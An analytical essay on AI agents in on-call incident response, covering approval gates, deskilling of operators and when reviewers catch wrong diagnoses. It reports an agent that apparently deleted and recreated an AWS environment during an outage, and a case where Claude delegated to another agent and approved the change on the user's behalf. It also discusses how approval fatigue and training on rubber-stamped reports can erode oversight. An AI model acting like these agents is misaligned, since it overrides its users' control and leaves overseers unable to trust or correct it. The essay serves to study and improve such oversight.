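Google reports two reductions in mean time to mitigate. The first comes from showing operators an "incident hypothesis", a single likely cause with suggested checks and links to evidence. Google found a 10 per cent reduction in an A/B test, which compares cases with and without the new feature. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report the number of incidents or a margin of error, so the precision of the estimate is unknown.

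The second reduction, of roughly 44 per cent, comes from investigation dashboards, which collect the evidence for an incident on one screen and run automated checks. Product teams have built a library of more than a hundred of these checks. The 44 per cent figure applies to "supported incidents", but the white paper doesn't explain which incidents those are or what Google compared them with. Operators can also start some repairs directly from the dashboard, so part of the reduction may come from faster repairs.

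The A/B test's 10 per cent is much smaller than Meta's 52 per cent, which came from a comparison without random assignment and is close to Google's 44. The tools differ, so this could be a coincidence, but the A/B test's figure seems the safer guide to what a suggested diagnosis achieves by itself.

Neither figure measures autonomous repair, because both tools leave the choice of mitigation to the operator. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but the white paper doesn't report how many repairs it made alone, how many were correct or how its speed compares with people's.

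The figures give Google's argument some indirect support. If incidents quadrupled and the dashboards cut the work on each by 44 per cent, operators would still have more than twice as much to do (4 × 0.56 = 2.24). Faster diagnosis alone couldn't offset that growth, so keeping up would require hiring more people, preventing more incidents or letting software do more of the repairs.

### Code review as the approval gate

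More frequent code changes also make the standard repair, returning to an earlier release, riskier. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when dozens of changes go out in quick succession, a rollback may remove security fixes along with the fault. They recommend instead switching off individual features and having AI write small patches that leave everything else in place.

Companies already have a routine for approving patches. A programmer proposes a change to shared code as a "pull request", and a colleague reviews it before it goes live. If an agent writes the pull request, the review becomes an approval gate, roughly equivalent to L2.

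AWS has published a working example that connects its DevOps Agent to its coding tool, Kiro. DevOps Agent investigates an alarm and writes a mitigation plan. The finished plan automatically starts Kiro, which edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request with DevOps Agent's reasoning in the description. The only manual step is a developer's approval, which triggers the deployment.

Kiro works unsupervised, so AWS approves its use of reading, writing and command-line tools in advance. An instruction file limits each fix to three existing files, forbids deletions and changes to the deployment machinery, and requires Kiro to change nothing if the plan is ambiguous. Ordinary code then checks the number of files, the protected files and the syntax before the pull request opens.

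AWS reports that customers and partners who tried DevOps Agent saw up to 75 per cent shorter repair times and 94 per cent accuracy on root causes. The 75 per cent is the best result, not a typical one. AWS doesn't explain who judged the root causes or which incidents they counted, so the 94 per cent can't be compared with Diviner's 45 per cent. Both AWS figures are for the investigating agent, so they don't show how often Kiro's patches work.

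The software company LaunchDarkly has a second agent check the diagnosis before any code is written. *Stories from the Factory Floor* (Salem, 2026) describes a triage agent that investigates each alert and writes a repair plan if it has at least medium confidence that the problem is real. A validator agent then rechecks the evidence and can approve, rewrite or reject the plan. A third agent, running on a cheaper model, writes the code and sends it to the on-call engineer for review. Salem reports that the validator catches overconfident plans, but doesn't say how many, or how many pull requests the engineers accept.

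LaunchDarkly's system records "a person declined this" separately from "no person has looked at this yet". If it stored both in the same column, it would treat a recurring fault that nobody had reviewed as one an engineer had already declined, and would suppress it.

Less reassuringly, the agents access the company's code through an employee's account, so their pull requests appear under that employee's name. Google requires agents to have their own identities so that engineers can trace every action to the agent that took it.

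Code review works well as a gate when the fault is in the code. The reviewer sees what will change, and automated tests can run first. But the reviewer can still approve a patch for the wrong fault. In the checkout incident, an agent might have proposed removing the new payment code in release 412. The patch would have touched one file, passed every check and come with accurate evidence. A reviewer who didn't think of the release switch would have had little reason to reject it. If Papapanagiotou and colleagues are right about rubber-stamping, review will become less effective as agents open more pull requests.

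### Whether to hand over the pager

In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), a podcast episode from late November, Nawaz Dhandala said he would give an AI agent the on-call pager today, though he would not have done so six months earlier. Dhandala runs OneUptime, which makes incident management software. He proposes that the agent investigate while the engineer sleeps, write a fix, and then wake the engineer to review and merge it. He would let agents release fixes alone in a test environment, but he wants a person involved in production.

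Darin Pope, one of the hosts, doubts that agents will be able to fix and release code without people in the next few years, because they may treat the symptom rather than the cause. If a program crashes because a value is missing, an agent may add a line that checks for the value without finding out why it was missing, which stops the crash but leaves the fault in place. Pope also said that many teams have no test environment, or have one that takes three hours to start, so their agents have nowhere safe to practise.

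At Dhandala's own company, OneUptime, the 22 engineers review the architecture and changes to the data model, but they don't read every line that their agents write. An engineer who gets a page at 3 a.m. may therefore have to judge a patch to code that no person has read. She can check whether the patch passes the tests, but an agent could do that without her.

Other vendors want to give agents a larger role. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports on a NeuBird product in which an agent acts as incident commander, coordinating the response and bringing in people when it needs their judgement. NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, says the product can roll out a security patch, with the customer's "approvals and gates", within milliseconds to seconds. No person can read a patch that fast, so the gates would have to be automatic rules or approvals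 given in advance. Ramakrishnan was promoting a new product and gave no measurements of how often its repairs are right.

Amazon now offers a way to enforce such rules through AWS Greenlight, which became available in preview on 1 December. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes it as an answer to agents that constantly wait for people. Customers write limits for their agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will stay within them. Writing limits is close to what Google wants people to do instead of approving each repair. But the proof can only be as useful as the limits. A rule that let agents undo any release less than a day old would have permitted the pointless rollback of release 412.

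### The AWS outage of December 2025

An outage at Amazon shows what can happen when someone sets an AI agent's limits wrongly. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the AI tool Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December. According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the results "small but entirely foreseeable".

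Amazon published a reply blaming "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured access rights, and denying that AI was the cause. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. In a statement carried by The Standard, a spokesperson called the interruption brief, and Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the problem. The newspaper had also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon said the claim that this second outage affected AWS was entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

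The main dispute is over permissions. Techzine reports that, according to employees, Amazon treats its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gives them the same permissions. The employees also said that the engineers in both cases did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected". In a statement to CRN, AWS called AI's involvement a coincidence, saying that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

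These accounts are compatible on most of the facts. The permissions were too broad, and the employees' claim that no second person had to approve the change is consistent with Amazon's decision to require peer review afterwards. Excessive permissions are dangerous with any tool, as Amazon says, but they only determine which actions are possible. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro chose the deletion from among those actions. Amazon's published reply does not mention a deletion. An engineer with the same permissions might have tried something less drastic first.

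Amazon's statements, including its point about authorisation, don't establish whether an engineer approved Kiro's deletion of the environment or someone had set Kiro to act without asking. In the first case human approval failed, while in the second nobody checked the action.

The outage is only weak evidence against Google's view, because Google's design includes safeguards against this kind of failure. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not let agents use their developers' standing credentials, because they fear that one bad prompt could bring down a global service. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas add that Google's tools carry labels such as "reversible" or "destructive", and that high-risk actions get stricter review. Under these rules, a request to delete an environment would probably have gone to a person.

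The outage is stronger evidence against the assumption that people who stop approving individual repairs will be good at setting limits. Someone at Amazon misconfigured that role, and evidently nobody noticed in time. A mistaken limit affects every repair until somebody finds it, whereas a mistaken approval affects only one. Amazon afterwards added safeguards including mandatory peer review for production access, which puts a second person back into the decision.

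## The view that reviewing an agent's work weakens the reviewer

Meta's arrangement depends on an operator who can tell a sound diagnosis from a false one, and Google's depends on one who can take over the incidents that AI Operator cannot solve. Some researchers and incident specialists think that working alongside agents gradually erodes the knowledge operators need for both jobs. Operators would still have the right to override a diagnosis but would no longer know when to use it. In the checkout incident, the operator doubted the claim about release 412 because she remembered how her team had installed it, and she found the real cause because she thought to check the database connections. An operator who had spent the past year approving agents' reports might not have doubted the claim or found the cause.

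### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this worry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants and aircraft whose designers regarded human operators as unreliable and automated whatever they could. The operators were left to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge thought only someone already running the process by hand could do this job.

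Part of Bainbridge's argument is that operators lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator moves a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching a machine, an experienced operator may be a beginner again when it fails. Knowledge fades too, because people can quickly recall only what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned by hand, and that their successors would lack that knowledge.

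Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Some came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking manual control. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't get that time, and the situation is probably unusual and needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely get to practise on them.

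She cites research showing that nobody can watch a quiet display attentively for more than about half an hour, but online services already use alerts for that monitoring. Her points about skill and context apply better to on-call work. Great Circle (2026) argues that engineers build up their awareness of a system as a side effect of routine work, and notice the value of that awareness only after the work has gone. According to InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026), speakers at the event where Long made her remarks warned that responders may lose context if they join only after an agent has done most of the investigation.

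Agents also take the routine incidents first. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want Google's agents to handle predictable failures, such as local shortages of capacity, so that engineers can concentrate on new and complex ones. John Allspaw, Long's colleague at Adaptive Capacity Labs, criticised this way of dividing work on his blog, Kitchen Soap, in 2013. He called it the "left-over" principle, under which machines do everything they can and people do the rest. New operators learn from routine incidents. Someone who has often seen a full connection pool in quiet periods will recognise one more quickly in a busy period.

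How much practice operators lose depends on how many incidents they still handle. Suppose six engineers share 10 incidents a week, or about 87 each a year. If agents resolve nine in ten, each engineer gets about 9 a year, all hard. If the number of incidents also quadruples, as it might with four times as many code changes, each engineer gets about 35. Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in their normal work. So the growth that Google cites as a reason for autonomy could also keep experienced operators in practice, though beginners would have to start with the hard cases.

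### From repeated approvals to worse training data

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. An agent asks for approval so often that its user stops reading the requests closely, which they call approval fatigue.
2. The user moves from doing the work to watching it, and loses track of what is happening.
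3. Without practice, the user's own skill at the task declines.
4. The user therefore misses more of the agent's errors and approves more bad actions.
5. If developers count these approvals as successes and train on them, the agent learns to write confident, easily skimmed reports, which make the next user still less likely to look hard.

They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper builds on earlier research, some of it Passi's own, and some steps of the argument are much better supported than others.

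The closest evidence on approvals comes from Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers tended to trust an agent's plan as a guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is direct evidence that skilled people take shortcuts when they supervise agents, but it doesn't establish that they rely on shortcuts more with each approval.

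Research on that question comes from medicine. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians whose software showed them reminders, and found that the chance of a clinician accepting a reminder fell by about 30 per cent with each additional one in a visit. Mitchell and colleagues instead expect operators to accept more as requests accumulate. The difference is probably because people under pressure choose whatever gets rid of the message fastest. A clinician can dismiss a reminder, but an operator trying to end an outage has to approve the agent's request before anything happens.

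Mitchell and colleagues rely on a much older experiment as evidence for the loss of awareness. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task and then made the automation fail. People with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. The researchers attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information. Since the loss appeared within an experiment, it can't have come from years of fading skill, and an operator could experience it on her first night with an agent.

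The best study of lost skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, some in the three months before the centres introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel and some in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

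The study was not randomized, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. But it did measure how well experts work alone once they are used to having help, which is the evidence the argument needs. Mitchell and colleagues cite no similar study of on-call engineers. Spotting a growth on a screen is quite different from working out why checkout is slow, and there is no good reason to expect the two skills to fade at the same rate.

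They also cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), in which 54 people wrote essays while sensors recorded their brain activity. Those who used a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. This only weakly supports the third step, because people may put less effort into an easier task without losing the ability to do the harder one.

The feedback loop is the most speculative step, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They point to research in which people preferred and trusted AI models that agreed with them too readily, so user ratings can reward the wrong behaviour. They don't cite a case of an incident agent that got worse because tired operators approved its work.

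Such a loop could begin in Google's process. When an operator declares an incident mitigated, the software suggests a record of what fixed it, which the operator accepts, edits or rejects. Google uses these responses to test and improve its agents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues designed the prompt to spare engineers tedious labelling, and it probably does. But an operator who has just ended an outage has little reason to question the suggestion. In the checkout incident, accepting it without checking would have recorded the return to release 411 as the correct repair.

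### What incident specialists have seen

Alex Palcuie helps keep Anthropic's Claude models running. In his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, published in August 2026, he asks what an engineer learns from approving a successful rollback when Claude found the error and suggested the fix. He says he has not resolved this. He thinks senior responders are good because they have been "burnt before". If agents take the easy incidents, junior engineers won't get that experience. Senior engineers may lose a strong incentive to remove recurring faults for good if those faults no longer wake them.

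Palcuie gives the example of a cache failure. Claude's servers cache intermediate results so that they don't have to process a whole prompt again for every word. When the cache fails, the servers have to redo that work, so requests and errors rise together. Each time Palcuie showed Claude the graph, it diagnosed a surge in demand and recommended more servers. He knew this was wrong because he had seen the same outage many times, but he says a new colleague would immediately believe the agent.

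Palcuie's other stories are more positive. On New Year's Eve, Claude traced server errors to thousands of fraudulent accounts. Palcuie would have passed the errors to another team as an ordinary bug. Another time, a colleague with two or three months on the team and no on-call training used Claude to find the source of a crash before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. An engineer might learn more from following an investigation like that than from struggling alone.

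J. Paul Reed manages incidents at the financial company Chime. His talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, published in May 2026, describes a team whose service, written in the programming language Go, mishandled an unusual case. An older Java version handled it properly, so the responders had AI translate the relevant code into Go. They put the result into production without tests, and it caused a second incident. They had used AI because they didn't know Go, so they couldn't review what it wrote. Reed thinks this made the incident two to three times as long, though he says he can't prove it.

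The Go story is good evidence that a review is of little use when the reviewer lacks the knowledge to carry it out. But these responders never had that knowledge, so the story is not evidence that AI destroys it. The person who wrote the service had left long before, which also happens where no AI is involved.

Sylvain Kalache, a former LinkedIn reliability engineer, predicts in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (2026) that the average incident will get shorter while complex incidents take much longer. Average times can hide this pattern. Suppose that 95 of 100 incidents are routine and fall from 30 minutes to 10, while the other five double from 4 hours to 8. The average still drops from about 41 minutes to 34. The reductions that Meta and Google report therefore don't count against his prediction, and testing it would require separate figures for their hardest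 incidents. Kalache offers no data to support it, and his employer, Rootly, has worked with Uptime Labs on the kind of incident simulation he recommends.

Allspaw objects to the division of labour itself. In his 2013 post he points to the safety researchers David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study people and their tools as a single "joint cognitive system". On this approach, a company should judge how well the operator and the agent solve incidents together, and a more accurate agent could still make the pair perform worse. In the interview Salter published, Allspaw adds to Long's point about trusting colleagues. He says responders also weigh what a colleague said earlier in the incident and how that colleague reached a conclusion. An operator who sees only a finished diagnosis has much less information with which to judge it.

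Reed uses the same idea to explain why automation makes a poor teammate. Members of a good incident team know what the others are paying attention to, can move them onto something more urgent, and can predict what they will do. He thinks people can do none of this with automation. That is too strong for the newest agents, since AI Operator shows its steps and takes directions while it works. Agents' behavior is still harder to predict. In one of Reed's cases, a user told Claude to ask before it changed a phrase. Claude gave the job to a second agent, then told that agent on the user's behalf that the change looked perfect.

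### Remedies and the tests behind them

Most of the proposed remedies return some of the work to the operator. In the simplest, she writes down her own view before she sees the agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't anchor her. In the checkout incident, she might have written "something is holding up requests before they reach the database" and then noticed that the 14:19 report did not explain it. In a related remedy, the software holds back the agent's answer for a short time or until she asks for it.

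Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested both ideas in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding an explanation did, but did not eliminate it. They worked best for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and operators in the middle of an outage would probably have even less patience for them.

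The delay need not prolong the incident, though. Diviner and Amazon's agent both need several minutes, so an operator who starts when the alert fires can form a view while the agent works. She does lose sleep, because she can no longer stay in bed until the diagnosis is ready.

Another design has the agent provide evidence but no conclusion. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found that people learned about nutrition when the AI gave them an explanation and left the decision to them, but not when it also gave a recommendation. An agent could likewise report that all 200 connections were busy and let the operator work out the diagnosis. This would suit a trainee handling a minor incident better than an expert handling a serious one.

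Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a similar idea in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants in a flight simulation had to notice when an automated engine monitor failed, and for the first 40 minutes they did this poorly. Some then did the monitoring by hand for 10 minutes, and afterwards they caught significantly more failures than those whose automation stayed on throughout. The experiment supports short spells of manual work as a way to restore attention, but it was too brief to show whether they preserve skill over years.

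An on-call team could copy this by hiding the agent's diagnosis in, say, one minor incident in ten. Teams could also rotate engineers between assisted and unassisted shifts, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, or limit how long one person spends approving requests. Neither Mitchell's group nor the incident specialists report a trial of these schemes in live operations. Unaided investigations might take longer, which would prolong some incidents for customers.

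Drills avoid that drawback. In the simulation Kalache describes, engineers handle an outage at a fictional shop, using real monitoring tools and answering messages from AI-generated colleagues, including an anxious chief executive. He compares this with aviation, where American rules require captains to pass a check or training session every six months, covering emergencies such as an engine failure on take-off. But he gives no results for engineers who have done the drills. His main example of a crash, TransAsia Flight 235, also shows the limits of drills, because its crew presumably had simulator training and still misidentified the failed engine.

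Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. An operator could, for example, practise using a generic mitigation to gain time, or finding out what a slow request is waiting for.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports already test luggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. A planted error could also prolong the harm in a live outage, so drills seem the right place for such tests. A team that ran them every few months would know whether its operators were getting worse at catching errors.

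### The incidents that agents will not solve

Papapanagiotou and colleagues reply that preserving manual skills that do not scale is counterproductive. They would rather have engineers set limits for agents and verify the data used to test them. An example in Reed's own talk supports their view. Few programmers still write assembly, the low-level code that compilers now produce, and hardly anyone thinks they should practise it every month.

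The comparison works only if agents become as dependable as compilers. A compiler almost never leaves a programmer to finish its job, whereas Google's agents hand an incident over to engineers when they cannot find a cause. Engineers who verify test data also still have to know which repair was right, and Google has not explained where they will learn this once agents handle most incidents.

Google's position therefore assumes that agents will leave few incidents unsolved, or that engineers who mostly design systems will be able to solve those incidents without much practice. It also assumes that agents will recognise their failures and hand over early enough. As models improve, it looks more likely that few incidents will be left unsolved. If agents learn to solve hard incidents faster than operators forget how, the loss of skill may never matter much. Mitchell and colleagues argue instead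 that the speed of change leaves people too little time to adapt.

People who want engineers to stay in practice have to assume that hard incidents will continue, that they will do enough damage to justify the effort, and that routine incidents teach the skills the hard ones require. The last assumption is plausible for a connection pool that fails in much the same way every time. It is less obvious for a fault that spreads through dozens of services in a way nobody has seen before, where broad knowledge of the design might help more than experience with many routine rollbacks.

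Google's argument is weakest when an agent does not detect its own error. After the rollback of release 412, the alert cleared, so the agent had no reason to call anyone. To catch the error, an operator would have had to doubt a repair that appeared to have worked, and she would have had little reason to do so after agents had been right for so long.

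## Whether operators can catch a wrong diagnosis in time

At QCon London, a software conference, Palcuie described how Claude misdiagnosed the lost cache but recognized the fraud on New Year's Eve. An operator who always believed Claude, or always doubted it, would have got one of these incidents wrong.

### A lost cache and a wave of fake accounts

The cache holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token (a word or part of a word) that the servers have processed. It can take up gigabytes and breaks easily. Rebuilding it for many prompts at once takes computing power that nobody had set aside.

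On Palcuie's graph of such an outage, requests roughly double when errors appear, and then both fall together. Claude read this as a surge in demand, which is reasonable because a rush of users would overload the servers and could produce the same pattern. But the graph doesn't show whether the requests caused the errors, the errors caused the requests, or something else caused both. To tell these explanations apart, an operator needs data that isn't on the graph, such as how often the servers found what they needed in the cache.

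A newcomer has little reason to look for that number, because Claude's answer fits everything on the screen and comes with an obvious remedy. Adding servers might even reduce the errors for a while, since the repeated work needs computing power, and the diagnosis would then look correct. Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times, and a note in its instruction file now covers this outage but not similar mistakes. He admits that people also see two lines move together and blame the latest release.

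The other case began on New Year's Eve, when requests to Claude Opus 4.5 started to fail. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate, using a file he had written about how a request travels through Anthropic's systems. Claude found that the errors came from image-processing code that had been running for weeks without trouble. It opened some of the failing requests and noticed one with exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending exactly 22 images, and all had started that night. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts whose email addresses followed the same pattern, created at nine a minute. The other 3,800 had not yet sent anything. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud.

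On his own, Palcuie would not have called the account abuse team on a holiday, and he couldn't have fully investigated the accounts, because he has no access to users' personal information.

Palcuie distinguishes observing a system, where he calls language models "superhuman", from interpreting the observations, where he trusts them much less. The fraud case doesn't fit that distinction very well, since Claude's interpretation was also right. A more useful distinction is how Claude reached each answer. It diagnosed the surge in demand from the shape of one graph, but in the fraud case it ran a series of queries, several of which could have proved it wrong. If the 22-image requests had come from long-standing customers with nothing in common, the fraud explanation would have been wrong. Palcuie could also rerun any of those queries himself.

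### Errors in the report and errors in the trajectory

An operator's chance of catching an error depends partly on where the error appears. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available language models on alerts from faults that researchers had deliberately caused in two test systems. One system had 24 components and five types of fault, and the other had 60 components and 15 types. The models had between 3 billion and 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some runs gave the model all the information at once, and others let it explore a knowledge graph of the system step by step. Each run had to end with three ranked causes, each with a component, a type of fault and a justification.

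The best model's first choice had the right component and type of fault in 31 per cent of runs on the smaller system and 3.5 per cent on the larger, compared with 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Those models are far weaker than the agents companies use now. In *Causely* (2026), a vendor's benchmark of 72 runs, agents built on newer models diagnosed a fault correctly 75 per cent of the time without the vendor's product. Some also reported incidents on a healthy system. The accuracy figures from Riddell's team are therefore out of date, but their account of how models go wrong is still useful.

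The researchers sorted the errors into 16 types and had GPT-5 label 3,073 of the runs. When two of the researchers checked 30 of these, their agreement score was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The table shows seven of the types, with rates for runs in which the model alternated between thoughts, queries and results.

| What the model did | Where an operator could see it | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
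| Relied on evidence too weak for its claim | Final report | 85% |
| Claimed a causal link with no support in the alerts or the system's structure | Final report, read beside a map of the system | 73% |
| Cited an alert or measurement that did not exist | Final report, read beside the raw records | 44% |
| Chose its evidence arbitrarily | Final report, read beside the full list of alerts | 36% |
| Repeated itself without making progress | Trajectory | 25% |
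| Settled on one cause too early | Mainly the trajectory | 24% |
| Kept a claim that later evidence contradicted | Trajectory | 5% |

An operator can spot most of the common errors in the final report, but only by comparing it with another source. For example, she can't tell a made-up alert from a real one until she searches for it.

The errors that best predict a wrong answer are mostly in the trajectory. Riddell and colleagues found that wrong answers were most clearly linked to settling too early, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to drop a contradicted claim. For each of these errors, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower in runs that contained it. Runs with weak evidence, the most common error, were correct more often, partly because the researchers counted a run as correct if any of its three proposed causes was right, and models often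 filled the second and third places with poorly supported guesses.

An operator who reads only the final report therefore misses three of the four best warning signs. She doesn't have time to read the whole trajectory during an incident, but software could check some of it for her. It could flag, for instance, that the agent considered only one cause, or that a query result in step 9 contradicted a claim from step 4. Meta's review agent already looks for conflicting evidence and unfinished tests.

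The study also suggests checking whether a diagnosis overlooks connections other than calls between services. Models given traces often concentrated on those calls and ignored other connections, such as two programs running on the same machine. Their answers usually improved when the researchers withheld the traces. The checkout incident involved a hidden connection of this kind, since checkout never called the stock report but both used the same pool of database connections.

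### What wrong advice did to nurses

In the interview Salter published, Long says bad AI predictions harm people's performance far more than good ones help it. She credits the point to a talk by Reed. The evidence behind her remark is probably an experiment with nurses, whose results Reed showed to incident responders in his talk on the ironies of automation.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, they also saw an AI prediction, given as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither. They then rated how concerned they were about the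 patient. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who had emergencies and low ratings to the rest.

Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. If performance means the gap between the ratings for the two groups of patients, a fall of 100 per cent means that participants could no longer tell the groups apart, and a larger fall means that they worried more about the wrong patients. This fits the researchers' observation that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

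Participants had found some of these cases easy without AI, and the data that made them easy was still on the screen. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed annotated data that pointed the other way. Morey and colleagues think participants could not reliably recognise a wrong prediction because the AI had changed how they assessed patients, not because they were lazy.

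The percentages compare the best predictions with the worst, so they don't show whether the AI did more harm than good overall, which depends on how often each kind occurs. Most participants were students, and all of them rated fixed cases. An operator has more chances to notice a mistake, because she can run another query, ask a colleague or watch what happens after a mitigation. But the nurses had the decisive data in front of them, while the checkout operator had to think of looking up a switch that appeared nowhere in the report. These differences mean we shouldn't expect the same percentages in incidents. Still, if nurses followed a wrong prediction with contrary evidence beside it, operators will probably sometimes follow a wrong diagnosis when all the evidence they can see supports it.

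Reed's conclusion that people do better when AI explains without recommending is only partly right. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, so they did less harm when the AI was wrong but also helped less when it was right. An agent that presented evidence without naming a cause might have spared Palcuie's new colleague the capacity theory, but it might also have left Palcuie treating the fraud as a bug.

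Studies of on-call engineers offer less direct evidence. *ARGUS* (2026) evaluated a diagnostic agent on one company's test cluster with six engineers from a single on-call team. The engineers verify each command before they run it, which helps guard against harmful commands, but a safe command can still address the wrong cause. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) covers eight on-call engineers who kept the final decision while an agent worked on their incidents, but it focuses on how they update runbooks. Neither study reports the share of wrong diagnoses that operators catch before acting on them, which is the most important figure for this question.

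### How many errors an operator has to catch

Even without that number, a calculation can show how large it needs to be. The earlier formula asked whether an operator should approve an agent's actions. This one asks whether she is better off having the agent's diagnosis at all. Let *a* be the share of diagnoses that are right, *g* the minutes a right one saves, *c* the share of wrong ones that she catches, and *h* the minutes she loses by following a wrong one. The average time saved per incident is

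*a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *c*) × *h*.

Suppose the agent is right 60 per cent of the time, a right diagnosis saves the operator 20 minutes, and a wrong one that she follows delays her by an hour. The right diagnoses save an average of 12 minutes per incident. If she catches none of the wrong ones, they add an average of 24 minutes, so the agent makes her slower overall. If she catches half, the agent saves no time on average. If she catches 80 per cent, it saves an average of 7.2 minutes per incident.

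The result depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. With the same values for *g* and *h*, an agent that is right more than 75 per cent of the time saves time on average even if she never catches an error. At 45 per cent, Diviner's rate for exact causes, she would have to catch about 73 per cent of the errors. This comparison understates Diviner's usefulness, because some of its other reports point in a useful direction or mark the cause as unknown. But it explains why Meta works so hard to make its agent stop before reaching a conclusion.

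The formula leaves out the time spent checking. If the operator spends 5 minutes checking every diagnosis, the saving falls from 7.2 minutes to 2.2. If the agent's report is so long that checking takes 8 minutes, she would be quicker without the report, even though she catches four errors in five. This supports Long's complaint about walls of text.

An average can also obscure rare but severe losses. Suppose one missed error in 20 loses ten hours and the rest still lose one hour each. The average loss then rises from 60 minutes to 87, and the operator has to catch about 66 per cent of the errors to break even, up from 50 per cent.

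How soon the operator abandons a wrong diagnosis that she missed at first also matters. *AI-Assisted Incident Response*, an essay for engineers, mentions a language model that attributed a communication error between processors to faulty hardware, when the cause was a wrong setting. Engineers followed the false lead for 30 minutes before they found the cause. If *h* is 30 minutes instead of 60, the agent in the example neither saves nor loses time overall when the operator catches nothing at first. Halving the time spent on each false lead saves as much time as catching half of them at the start.

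The easier improvement may be for a team to agree that if no new evidence has confirmed a diagnosis within 15 minutes, someone has to start on a different explanation. This doesn't require anyone to recognise a wrong diagnosis on sight, which the nurses could not reliably do. A recovery alone should not count as confirmation, though, since the rollback of release 412 also brought one.

### What an override rate can show

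Companies can easily count how often their operators override the agent, but that count may not show how well they check its diagnoses. *AI-Assisted Incident Response* proposes that operators who override or escalate fewer than 5 per cent of recommendations are rubber-stamping, and that a rate above 30 per cent means the model is "miscalibrated". The essay gives no data for either threshold.

An override can be right or wrong. Let *f* be the share of correct diagnoses that operators wrongly reject. The override rate is then

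(1 − *a*) × *c* + *a* × *f*.

Suppose two teams each receive 2,000 diagnoses, and both reject 5 per cent of the correct ones. Team A's agent is right 90 per cent of the time, and its operators catch half of the errors. Team B's agent is right 95 per cent of the time, and its operators catch 95 per cent of the errors.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong diagnoses that operators catch | 100 | 95 |
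| Correct diagnoses that operators reject | 90 | 95 |
| Total overrides | 190 | 190 |
| Override rate | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Errors that operators miss | 100 | 5 |
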